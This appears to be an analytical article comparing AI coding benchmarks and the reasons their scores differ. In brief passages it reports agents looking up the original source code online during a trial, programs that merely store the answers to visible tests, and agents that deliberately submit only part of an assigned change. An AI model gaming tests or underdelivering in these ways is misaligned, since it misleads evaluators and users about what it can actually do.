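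Tessl builds the kind of system that the paper argues benchmarks should measure, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, the paper's first proposal is the easiest to adopt. ARC Prize already comes close to it by testing models with two harnesses and labelling each score, and a coding leaderboard could do the same by rerunning its top few models with a second harness.

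## Can models build a whole program from scratch?

Differences in setup also explain much of an apparent contradiction in results on larger projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench in May 2026, but scored 56% on MirrorCode in June. The two benchmarks test nearly the same skill. In both, an agent is given a working program and must write another that behaves the same way, without seeing the original's source code.

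For example, to copy a calendar utility, one of MirrorCode's simpler programs, an agent can run the original for February 2024, see how it lays out a month of 29 days, write code that does the same, and compare the two outputs. But many versions of the Unix calendar jump from 2 to 14 September in 1752, when Britain changed calendars. If the agent never tries that month, its copy will look correct but fail a hidden test that includes it.

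### How ProgramBench works

Researchers, mainly at Meta and Stanford, built ProgramBench from open-source projects that each produce a standalone program, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video, and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest 2.7 million.

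For each project, an agent compiled the source code into an executable, the file that a computer runs, and collected the instructions for using it. The agent under test gets the executable, the instructions and any sample files it couldn't reasonably make itself, such as images. It can run the executable any number of times but can't read the file, so it can't work backwards from the machine code. It has no internet access, because models in a trial had looked up the source code. The agent chooses the programming language and the design, and submits source code with a script that builds the program.

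An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests. It studied the source code, ran the original program with many inputs and recorded the results, then wrote more tests for lines of code the earlier tests had not reached. The designers discarded tests that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program passed. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

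The tests check only behaviour, so an agent can't fail for giving a function the wrong name, as it could in the Pylint task. *ProgramBench* also reports that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test of an undocumented option. In a sample of 100 programs, the hidden tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. But they ran only 47% of FFmpeg's lines and 13% of those in Doxygen, a documentation generator, so a copy of either could pass with much of the program missing.

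Nine models attempted the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, under a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours per program. No model passed every test for any program. These are the results for five of the nine:

| Model | Programs with every test passed | Programs with at least 95% passed | Average calls to the model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
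| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

A copy that passes 95% of 770 tests fails about 38 of them, and even one failure can come from a fundamental flaw. The designers therefore recommend using partial scores only to compare models.

### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June. The benchmark's 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and biology.

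The agent again gets an executable and its documentation, but it also gets most of the tests. According to Epoch AI, 66% are visible on average, and the agent can use a special tool to check its current code against them without ending the run. The hidden tests catch programs that merely store the right answer to each visible test. The evaluator assigns the programming language and runs the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, so the code can't pass by calling it. The printed output must match the original's exactly on every test.

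Budgets are much larger too. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* points out that many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 for work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit that biologists use to read and edit evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one they failed involved date annotations in a rarely used command. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but gotree still counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's own rule.

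The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes a more lenient count from the launch write-up, in which 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run. Like pass@k, that count credits the best of many attempts, here by several models and in several languages. Four more programs had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, and gotree must be one of them. Ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, was the hardest program for the models.

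Reports differ on the largest programs. The Decoder says that every model failed every task in the "large" group. The write-up that Clark quotes says that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both could be right, because the write-up also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt despite the failed test.

Lines of code are a poor guide to the size of these tasks. One target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders columns in a table, but it is listed at 87,000 lines, presumably because that figure covers the whole toolkit the command belongs to.

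### How long would a person take?

Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 times as long as Opus 4.7 took. The range is wide because nobody timed an engineer doing the work.

Even an accurate estimate would be a poor guide to how well the model handles other projects of the same length. Rebuilding gotree takes a person weeks partly because it has 40 commands to get exactly right. An agent can write them quickly and check them immediately against the original program and the visible tests. Another project might take a person just as long because its users disagree about what they want, and writing code quickly would help much less with that.

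### Why did the results differ?

Both benchmarks tested Opus 4.7, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The four main possible explanations are the pass rule, the choice of programs, spending and the visible tests.

Both benchmarks count a program as solved only if it passes every test, so MirrorCode's 56% does not come from a more lenient threshold. Partial scores also differ. Failed MirrorCode runs typically pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder, while Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on only six of ProgramBench's 200 programs.

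However, if a program must pass every test, one faulty test can fail a correct program. When Anthropic later ran the 200 original programs through ProgramBench's hidden tests, 34 scored below 90%. Anthropic attributes this to flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The designers had tried to remove such tests, so differences between the machines may have brought the problem back.

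If the originals behaved the same way in May, even a perfect copy would have failed at least 17% of the tasks. That could explain part of the score of zero but not all of it, because the other 166 tasks were mostly sound and the models were usually well short of 95% on those too.

The choice of programs matters, but size alone can't explain the benchmarks' different results. ProgramBench includes FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, which are far bigger than gotree, but more than half of its programs are smaller than gotree, and no model fully rebuilt even the smallest. A more likely explanation is how the designers chose the programs. ProgramBench's collection method accepts any project that produces an executable. MirrorCode has far fewer programs, some with only a subset of the original's features, and Epoch AI says that each MirrorCode task gives the agent enough information to succeed. This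 explanation is mostly inference, and testing it would require giving the same agent both sets of programs under the same conditions.

Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, about one sixty-sixth of what it spent on gotree. Higher limits alone would have changed ProgramBench results very little, because in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs the agent submitted its program before reaching any limit. Only one run used all 1,000 steps, and 29 of the 34 runs that ran out of time were by Opus 4.6.

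The agents stopped early. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never went back to change a file. *ProgramBench* concludes that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right, but the same models might have done much better if something had kept them working. All nine ran at their developers' default settings, in a harness that did not show them how many tests they were failing.

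MirrorCode gives the agent visible tests, so 40 failures show that the program isn't finished and usually where to look. In ProgramBench, the agent can compare its copy with the original, but it has to choose the inputs itself, so it can easily stop without fixing the September 1752 problem.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 770 tests and the agent's first full version has a 99% chance of passing each one. If the tests were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be

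0.99⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.04%

Now suppose the agent can see 66% of the tests and repairs every failure among them. Only the 262 hidden tests can still go wrong, and its chance becomes

0.99²⁶² ≈ 7%

If the first version had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, the same step would raise the overall chance from 46% to 77%. Real failures aren't independent, because one bug can break many tests. This makes all of these chances higher and means fixing a visible failure will often fix hidden ones.

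The task could be cheating-proof in MirrorCode's sense without visible tests, but the visible tests make it easier in a way that a real project might not. A company replacing an old system may have many tests, or none. ProgramBench's two extra experiments changed the programming language and internet access but kept the tests hidden, so the effect of visible tests is still inferred.

The most plausible explanation is that visible tests prompted agents to keep working and large budgets allowed them to. Researchers could test this directly by running one model on the same 20 programs four times, once for each combination of visible tests or none and instructions to keep working or none. This would be cheap by the standards of these benchmarks.

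### Did the models remember the originals?

The programs in both benchmarks are open source, so models have probably seen much of their code in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

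That conclusion is reasonable but limited. The successes suggest that a model can rebuild a program it hasn't memorised, at least as far as the screen could detect, and the failures show that remembering some of the code isn't enough. But neither result shows how many points memory added. A model might also know a program's behaviour from manuals and forum posts without being able to recite its code, and that knowledge would help it decide what to try.

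ProgramBench tested whether models relied on remembered code by making them write in a different language from the original, so that they couldn't copy it directly. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. If copying from memory had explained most of the scores, nearly every model should have done worse.

Some models may have improved under the restriction because they are better at Python than at the language they would have chosen. The share of runs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. The change of language also makes the drop for the two Claude models hard to interpret. They may have been unable to use remembered code, or had to switch to a language that suited them or the program less well.

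### What the rebuilt programs look like

Benchmarks that ask for a change to existing code reveal little about how a model would organise a project of its own. ProgramBench leaves that choice entirely to the model, and *ProgramBench* compares the results with the originals. The comparison covers 207 runs in which the model's program passed at least 75% of the tests. These are the medians:

| | Original | Model's version |
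|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Levels of folders | 2 | 1 |

The models also wrote fewer and longer functions than the original programmers. Of the four models that the designers examined more closely, Opus 4.7 wrote 29% as many functions as the programmers did, and GPT-5.4 only 10%. The four models' functions were 8% (GPT-5.4) to 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) longer.

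Some of the code is probably missing because features are missing, since a version could fail a quarter of the tests and still be in the comparison. Original programs also contain code that the tests never run. The originals in this comparison, with a median of 3,068 lines, are much smaller than those in the benchmark as a whole, so the figures mostly describe the easier programs.

Using fewer files isn't necessarily worse, either. A short program in one file can be easier to follow than the same code spread over 15. The grader tests only the program's behaviour, so the models had no reason to plan for future changes or for other programmers. The results show what models do when nobody asks for a particular structure. They would be more worrying if the models had written this way after being told that a team would maintain the program for years.

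Sonnet 4.6 built up its programs gradually, making an average of 18.3 changes to existing files per run, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.4. All four models examined closely spent the largest share of their steps writing code, and 23% to 34% of their steps trying out the original program.

### Three scores for Claude Fable 5.1

On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's designers, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task, the first that any model had solved. It succeeded at both the "high" and "extra high" reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. This fits the idea that the models in the original test had stopped too early, but GPT-5.5 was also newer than any OpenAI model in that test, which could also explain the result.

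By September, the scores had become much harder to compare. For Claude Fable 5.1, figures of 87.6%, 55.5% and 7% were all in circulation.

The highest score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. It is a partial score, the average share of hidden tests that the model's programs passed. Anthropic also left out the 34 tasks with unreliable tests, ignored any other test that the original program failed, and removed the six-hour limit. Each change is defensible, but most of them can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

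The other two figures come from secondhand copies of public leaderboards. The 55.5% is probably the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests, which ProgramBench calls "almost resolved". It equals 111 of 200 tasks, and no whole number of Anthropic's 166 tasks rounds to it. The 7% is probably the share that passed every test.

| Score | What it counts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 87.6% | Average share of hidden tests passed | 166 |
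| 55.5% | Probably programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Probably all 200 |
| 7% | Probably programs with every test passed | Not clear |

Read this way, the three scores are compatible. Suppose 7% of the programs pass every test, another 48.5% pass an average of 97.5%, and the remaining 44.5% pass an average of *x*. An overall average of 87.6% then requires

0.07 + 0.485 × 0.975 + 0.445*x* = 0.876

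which makes *x* about 75%. The calculation ignores the differences in tasks and time limits, but it shows that one model could easily earn all three scores. It would be producing many nearly complete programs and very few exact copies.

The average is also the least useful of the three for separating strong models. Anthropic reported averages of 87.6% for Fable 5.1, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. The average might help a buyer who wants a rough working version, but someone replacing a program that other software depends on needs to know how often the copy is exact, because a single changed output could break that software.

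Fable's safety filters also make these scores harder to interpret. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, which would mean that Claude Opus 4.8 took over at some point in every task. Working out how an unknown executable behaves resembles a step in some cyberattacks, which may have triggered the filters.

The problem was smaller for Fable 5.1, at least in Anthropic's tests of several agents working together. Claude Opus 5 handled at least one turn in 72% of those runs but under 1% of all turns. Anthropic still advises using those scores only to compare setups. A team of five agents reached an average of 60% of tests passed in half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent that could start helpers at any time achieved the highest final score. Both multi-agent setups used more tokens to get their results sooner.

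### Where scores stood in late 2026

In October 2026, secondhand copies of the ProgramBench leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.5% "almost resolved", up from 3.0% for Opus 4.7 in May. Higher reasoning settings may explain some of that rise, but a change this large almost certainly reflects better models too.

The room for improvement may be smaller than it looks. If the 34 unreliable tasks behave on the official leaderboard as they did for Anthropic, even a faithful copy would score below 95% on each of them, and the highest realistic score would be about 83%. Opus 5.5 would then be within 13 points of that.

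In November, a copy of the results from Vals AI's version of ProgramBench listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 19%. This score comes from a different evaluator and seems to count only programs that pass every test, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is worse than Opus 5.5. By that stricter measure, even the best models still usually produce programs that fail at least one test. In October, *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, used ProgramBench because it has many tasks that the best agents can't complete.

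MirrorCode's scores have a similar problem, because Epoch AI changed the setup after the June results. The regularly updated leaderboard drops the small programs, which every model in June could rebuild reliably, and keeps the 15 medium and large ones. Models rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada, which has much less public code to learn from. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

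The original study covered all 25 programs, usually allowed 1 billion tokens, and had no time limit. The new rules would not allow the 19-day run. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A model could score below 56% on the current leaderboard and still be better than Opus 4.7 was in June.

MirrorCode's own estimate of progress avoids this problem by using one setup throughout. According to the launch write-up, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as the calendar utility.

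### Someone else decided what to build

Every task in ProgramBench and MirrorCode starts from a finished product. ProgramBench compares running the executable to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses an option. But running the executable gives an immediate and nearly always consistent answer, and the required behavior never changes. A real product manager may not know the answer, and two users may give opposite ones.

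Gotree's developers had to find out which operations biologists needed, choose the 40 or so commands, and decide what each should do with a damaged file. Opus 4.7 could discover all of these decisions by running the program. It still had to design the code, which is more than a bug-fixing benchmark requires, but it didn't have to judge whether a command was worth including.

Clark concludes more broadly from MirrorCode that agents can explore an unfamiliar environment and learn to reproduce what they find there. The results support this for command-line programs that an agent can run thousands of times without risk. Experimenting is riskier in most environments. For example, an engineer can't cause thousands of errors in a bank's payment system to learn how it handles them.

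In a comment below Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a reader argues that most of MirrorCode's programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so agents can write the functions one at a time. This describes gotree fairly well, since it has many separate commands. It fits pkl less well, because the parts of a programming language have to work together, and a mistake in how it reads expressions affects nearly everything else.

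Both benchmarks also check only a program's output. *ProgramBench* acknowledges that a copy could pass even if it were orders of magnitude slower than the original or used far more memory. For a database such as SQLite, that would make the copy useless to most users.

Other benchmarks give the model a written description instead of the finished program. SWE-AGI asks agents to build software such as parsers and interpreters from published technical standards. They must write it in MoonBit, a young language with relatively little public code that models could have memorized. ProjDevBench gives agents whole programming projects and evaluates the code with automatic tests and an AI review. In Vibe Code Bench, from Vals AI, the model builds a web application from a description, and an automated browser tests it.

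Scores on Vibe Code Bench seem to have risen quickly. Tokenfeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* reports that Fable 5 scored 90.35% and that no model had exceeded 20% six months earlier. Tokenfeed is a news feed that reports other people's results, so the exact figures need some caution.

A written description leaves more decisions to the agent than an executable does, and the agent has to make them sensibly. But someone has still chosen the application, listed its features and decided which of them to test. To measure how well an agent decides what to build, a benchmark would have to give the agent a group of users with a problem and then find out whether they wanted what it built. That would be slow and expensive, and two evaluators might reasonably disagree about the score.

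## Can models make large changes to large existing systems?

Most professional programmers change software that other people wrote and customers already use, whereas an agent that rebuilds gotree can organise the code in any way. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives an example from a real company whose software sent every invoice without tax. The agent had to change the software so that each business on the platform charged the right amount of tax.

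The agent first has to find the relevant code, including the code that runs after a customer pays, because the company must then report the sale to a tax authority. There may also be dependencies the instruction doesn't mention. If a sales report reads the invoice totals, for example, its numbers will change too. When the tax service rejects an address, the agent has to report the problem without stopping the invoice, but the instruction doesn't say where to report it, so the agent has to follow the company's convention by checking how its code reports other problems. The tax calculation, the invoice and the report to the tax authority all have to change together.

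Hidden dependencies seem to matter more in larger projects, up to a point. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined reviewers' comments on changes proposed by agents. Comments were more likely to mention code outside the change in larger projects, though the trend levelled off at around 3,400 code files. This is only indirect evidence, because a reviewer may mention other code without having found a mistake.

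Agents seem good at following conventions they can see. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had to choose how to handle errors, and all 468 of their working solutions copied the style of nearby code. That helps unless the nearby code is the outdated part that the team is trying to replace. Agents also can't draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of 19 developers using Cursor, in which the main barrier was the agent's lack of knowledge about the project. Agents succeeded more often when the developers supplied that knowledge.

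### LoLBench: tasks from design proposals

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change in a written proposal before anyone writes the code. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 of these proposals into tasks. The proposals come from 29 systems, including the Python and Java languages, Kubernetes (which runs software across many machines) and Kafka (which passes data between programs).

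A proposal qualified only if the system had at least 50,000 lines of code and a single merged change had carried it out, with at least 1,000 changed lines across at least 10 files. Most tasks are far above these minimums. The average system has 2.4 million lines, and the average change covers 5,499 lines in 65 files. (A few huge tasks raise these averages. The medians are 1.5 million lines of code, 2,774 changed lines and 39 files.)

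The agent receives the proposal and the code from before the change. Proposals average about 5,000 words, but they explain what the change should achieve and leave much of the detail open. They name only 7.3% of the classes (basic units of code) that the reference solution adds or changes.

Other benchmarks tell the agent more about the solution, partly because tests have to call parts of the agent's code. *FeatureBench* (2026) gives the agent exact interfaces, such as the names and inputs of functions, so that its code matches the tests. This avoids unfair failures like the one in the Pylint task, but it also does some of the design work for the agent. Benchmarks that share the label "feature implementation" can differ in how much help they give and what kinds of changes they include. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), FEA-Bench supplies function signatures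 for new components, while FeatBench gives no hints but includes only changes to existing functions.

LoLBench's hidden tests check behaviour through the system's public interfaces, so agents can structure the code in their own way. To find gaps in the tests, Peng and colleagues made 1,688 deliberately wrong versions of the reference solutions, for instance with an incorrect default value. The projects' original tests caught only 61% of them. After the researchers added 754 tests, the full set caught 96%.

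### One task: replacing Python's parser

One LoLBench task is to replace the parser in CPython, the standard version of Python. A parser works out the structure of a program's text before the program runs. CPython's old parser could look only one word or symbol ahead. This caused trouble with expressions such as `n := 5`, which names a value inside a longer expression, because the parser couldn't determine at `n` whether `:=` would follow. CPython's developers worked around this with a rule that allowed almost anything before `:=`, even nonsense such as `[x for x in y] := [1,2,3]`, and wrote separate code to reject the nonsense later.

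PEP 617 proposes a parser that tries each possibility in order until one matches. Developers can then write the intended rule directly in Python's grammar.

To carry out the proposal, an agent has to:

1. write a program that turns a grammar file into a working parser
2. describe the whole Python language in the new grammar notation
3. connect the new parser to the compiler and to Python's own parsing functions
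4. add a command-line flag and an environment variable for switching between the two parsers
5. keep the old parser working.

The new parser becomes the default, so one mistake in the grammar could break code far from the change. Python's standard library alone has about 750,000 lines in 1,641 files.

The instructions name ten functions and classes that the new parser generator must provide, and the folder they belong in, presumably because the tests call them. But the agent still has to find out which parts of CPython depend on the old parser.

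LoLBench blocks internet access, but the real parser has been public since 2020, so the agent may have memorized it during training. Peng and colleagues don't list this contamination as a limitation. If it affected the scores, it probably made them too high.

### How the agents did

Peng and colleagues tested six models with up to five harnesses each, for 28 combinations. They gave each agent one attempt per task and up to six hours. They also matched tests to sections of the proposals, and counted a section as completed if all its tests passed.

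| Model | Tasks resolved, depending on harness | Sections completed, best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10–14% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3–5% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 1–5% | 11.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0–3% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0–2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0–1% | 4.8% |

The strict pass rule only partly explains the low resolved rates, since even the best agent, Opus 5 with Claude Code, completed only about a quarter of the sections. It also failed 27% of the tests that had passed before the change. That figure may overstate how many old features it broke individually, because a system that no longer builds would fail all its tests at once.

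A score of 14% from one attempt at each of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between harnesses for Opus 5 could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the other models is more convincing, because it came first with every harness that could run it. The harness had a clearer effect on cost. Opus 5 resolved 14 tasks with Claude Code at an average of $15.30 per task, and the same number with mini-SWE-agent at $43.60 per task.

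The test did not include stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best models may already score well above 14% on it, given how quickly ProgramBench scores rose between May and October.

### Did they fail to find the code?

Peng and colleagues blame incomplete searching more than anything else. Agents spent 60% of their steps looking for relevant code while writing their first version, but depending on the agent, they opened only 46% to 86% of the existing files that the reference solution changed. Nearly all the agents edited 37% to 65% of those files.

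The researchers divided the blame for each failed task among several possible causes. Problems finding the code accounted for about a third of the blame, and problems editing it for just over a quarter. Nearly all of the blame for finding code came from cases where an agent changed some of the reference solution's files but missed others.

That pattern can have causes other than a failed search. Where the original programmers changed 39 files, an agent with a different but valid design might need to change only 30 of them. An agent might also find every file but give up halfway. Some agents may have deliberately done less than the proposal asked. Misjudging the scope was by far the most common problem in understanding the task, and the AI judge had instructions to look for agents that called the work too large and submitted only part of it. So the analysis is good evidence that agents make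 incomplete changes, but weaker evidence about why.

Agents also missed chances to catch their own omissions. For all 28 agents, the most common failure to check the work was running no recognisable test.

### What private code adds

Real-SWE, released in September 2026, has ten tasks and uses code that Specific Labs licensed from companies. One company makes an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users, and another has processed over 100,000 bank statements. Eight models attempted each task eight times, using harnesses meant to reflect how company engineers work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest at 16.2%.

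Testing models on private code guards against contamination and answer retrieval, and also shows how well they work on unfamiliar projects. In 2025, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 23.1% on public code to 14.9% on code from private companies, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The scores may have fallen partly because the code was unfamiliar, but the private tasks may also have been harder.

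We can't conclude much about company software in general from ten tasks. If every task were equally hard for Fable 5.1, the standard error of its score would be about 5 points. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 15 points, however many times it repeated them. Fable 5.1 had 31 successful runs and GPT-6 Astra had 27, a lead that four extra successes on a single task could produce.

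Outsiders also can't check whether the tests are fair. If Real-SWE had the same share of faulty tasks as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, about three would be faulty, and perhaps nobody outside Specific Labs would know. The company chose the code, ran the tests and published the results, and it probably has a commercial interest in showing that private code is a better test than public code.

### DeepSWE and FrontierSWE

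DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so agents have no public fix to find. In one task, the agent must add a third number to a small programming language's syntax for selecting part of a list, so that `value[start:end:step]` can skip items. According to Epoch AI, a hand-written program for each task checks how the code behaves, not whether it matches a particular implementation, and each agent attempts the full set four times.

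Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (10 September 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first on DeepSWE 1.1 with 74.1%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scored 73.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%. These scores are not far above the 70% that *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported for GPT-5.5 soon after DeepSWE's launch, though the benchmark version may have changed in between.

FrontierSWE has longer tasks, but most of its published examples are not changes to a large existing system. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists rewriting the version-control program git in another language, training a weather-forecasting model and decoding speech from brain recordings. The September 2026 version has 34 tasks and allows up to 20 hours for each. It gives partial credit and averages five runs, so its scores are not the percentage of tasks resolved. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task on the original version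 and failed almost all of the tasks, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

The line counts below come from a comparison by Peng and colleagues, and SWE-bench Verified is there for contrast.

| Benchmark | Average codebase | Average change | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 254,000 lines | 38 lines in 3 files | Hidden tests | 97% (Claude Opus 5, run by Vals AI, September 2026) |
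| DeepSWE 1.1 | 67,000 lines | 1,670 lines in 12 files | Hand-written behaviour checks | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra, listed by Cognition, September 2026) |
| LoLBench | 2.4 million lines | 5,499 lines in 65 files | Hidden tests through public interfaces | 14% (Claude Opus 5, run by Peng and colleagues, September 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Private company code | Can span many files | Checks of required behaviour | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1, run by Specific Labs, September 2026) |
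| FrontierSWE v2 | Examples are mainly new programs and research | Up to 20 hours of agent work | Partial credit from 0 to 100% | Agents failed almost every task in the original version |

### Is the problem size or vague instructions?

A large codebase doesn't necessarily make a task hard. SWE-bench Verified's codebases are nearly four times as large as DeepSWE's, yet its top score is much higher. The results within LoLBench are also mixed. If each system's size counts once per task, the systems written in Go average about 1.8 million lines and those in C or C++ about 1.9 million. But agents passed 13.5% of the new-behaviour tests in Go and 48.5% in C and C++. (In Java, where the systems average about 3.9 million lines, the pass rate was only 6.0%.)

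The size of the change looks more important. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE but at most 5% on LoLBench, where the average change touches more than five times as many files. Small errors add up quickly in a change that large. If an agent had a 97.5% chance of handling each file correctly, and the chances were independent, it would complete

0.975¹² ≈ 74%

of changes to 12 files, but only

0.975⁶⁵ ≈ 19%

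of changes to 65 files. A drop this large could therefore happen even if both sets of instructions were equally clear.

DeepSWE's descriptions are clearer, though, mentioning 31.8% of the relevant class names compared with LoLBench's 7.3%. To measure how much the missing detail matters, Peng and colleagues reran three agents on the same 100 tasks and gave them a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the reference solution.

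| Agent | Proposal alone | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

With the extra details, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the three, did about as well as Opus 5 had done without them. Since the systems and the required changes stayed the same, the gain must come from the added information. But even with the details, Opus 5 failed two-thirds of the tasks, so unclear instructions can't be the whole problem.

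Of the evidence here, this comparison comes closest to separating the effect of a system's size from the effect of a vague proposal, but it doesn't separate them completely. The interface description specifies details that the proposal left open, and the file list identifies where to work, which is hard to discover mainly because the system is large. The agents received both together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Giving some agents only the file list and others only the interface description would separate the two effects.

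Other studies cover parts of the question. *LHAW* (2026) proposes a way to remove information from long tasks step by step and check whether agents then fail. *AM-Bench* (2026) predicts that clearing up unclear context by giving agents the information they ask for would raise their success rate by about 8 points, but its tasks go beyond coding.

Evidence on size has similar gaps. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its new tasks change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and SWE-2's from 50.0% to 23.9%. However, Cognition also made the grading stricter, which could explain much of the fall. Some small changes are also very hard. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that tasks with simple fixes could be too hard for every agent it studied if solving them required understanding how the whole system fits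 together.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE and 16.2% on Real-SWE, although Specific Labs rates Real-SWE's instructions as about as specific as DeepSWE's. If that rating is right, vague instructions can't explain the gap. Company rules, outside services and unfamiliar code could explain it, but so could faulty tests.

Weak feedback may matter too. LoLBench agents can run the project's existing tests to check whether they broke an old feature, but they have no ready-made tests for the new one. Researchers could measure the effect of feedback by showing agents some of the hidden tests, as MirrorCode does. They could also measure the effect of the change's size by assigning one section of a proposal at a time, since LoLBench already links its tests to sections. If agents completed most sections separately but still failed whole proposals, the size of the change would be the main obstacle.

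## Would maintainers accept the code, and does it last?

An agent can pass every hidden test with code that a project's maintainers would reject. A maintainer reads each change before it enters Django or Python and may send it back because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or edits unrelated files. SWE-bench counts a task as resolved when the tests pass, without anyone reading the code.

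### What maintainers made of passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on how much this matters. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.) METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches and decide whether they would merge each one. Five models had written the patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 patches had passed the tests. The rest were used to check whether the tests reject good work, which they did on only one of 27 tasks.

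METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which patches were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated that rate as the ceiling and divided every model's merge rate by it. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If *s* is the average share of tasks on which a model passed the tests and *m* is the share on which maintainers would have merged its patch, then

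s − m = 34.9

s − m/0.68 = 24.2

which makes *s* about 58% and *m* about 23%. So the maintainers would have merged roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 54%, and about 30 if it were 82%. There is still a gap in both cases, but the estimate is too imprecise to quote to a decimal place.

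The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Better tests could have caught the first two kinds of failure. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

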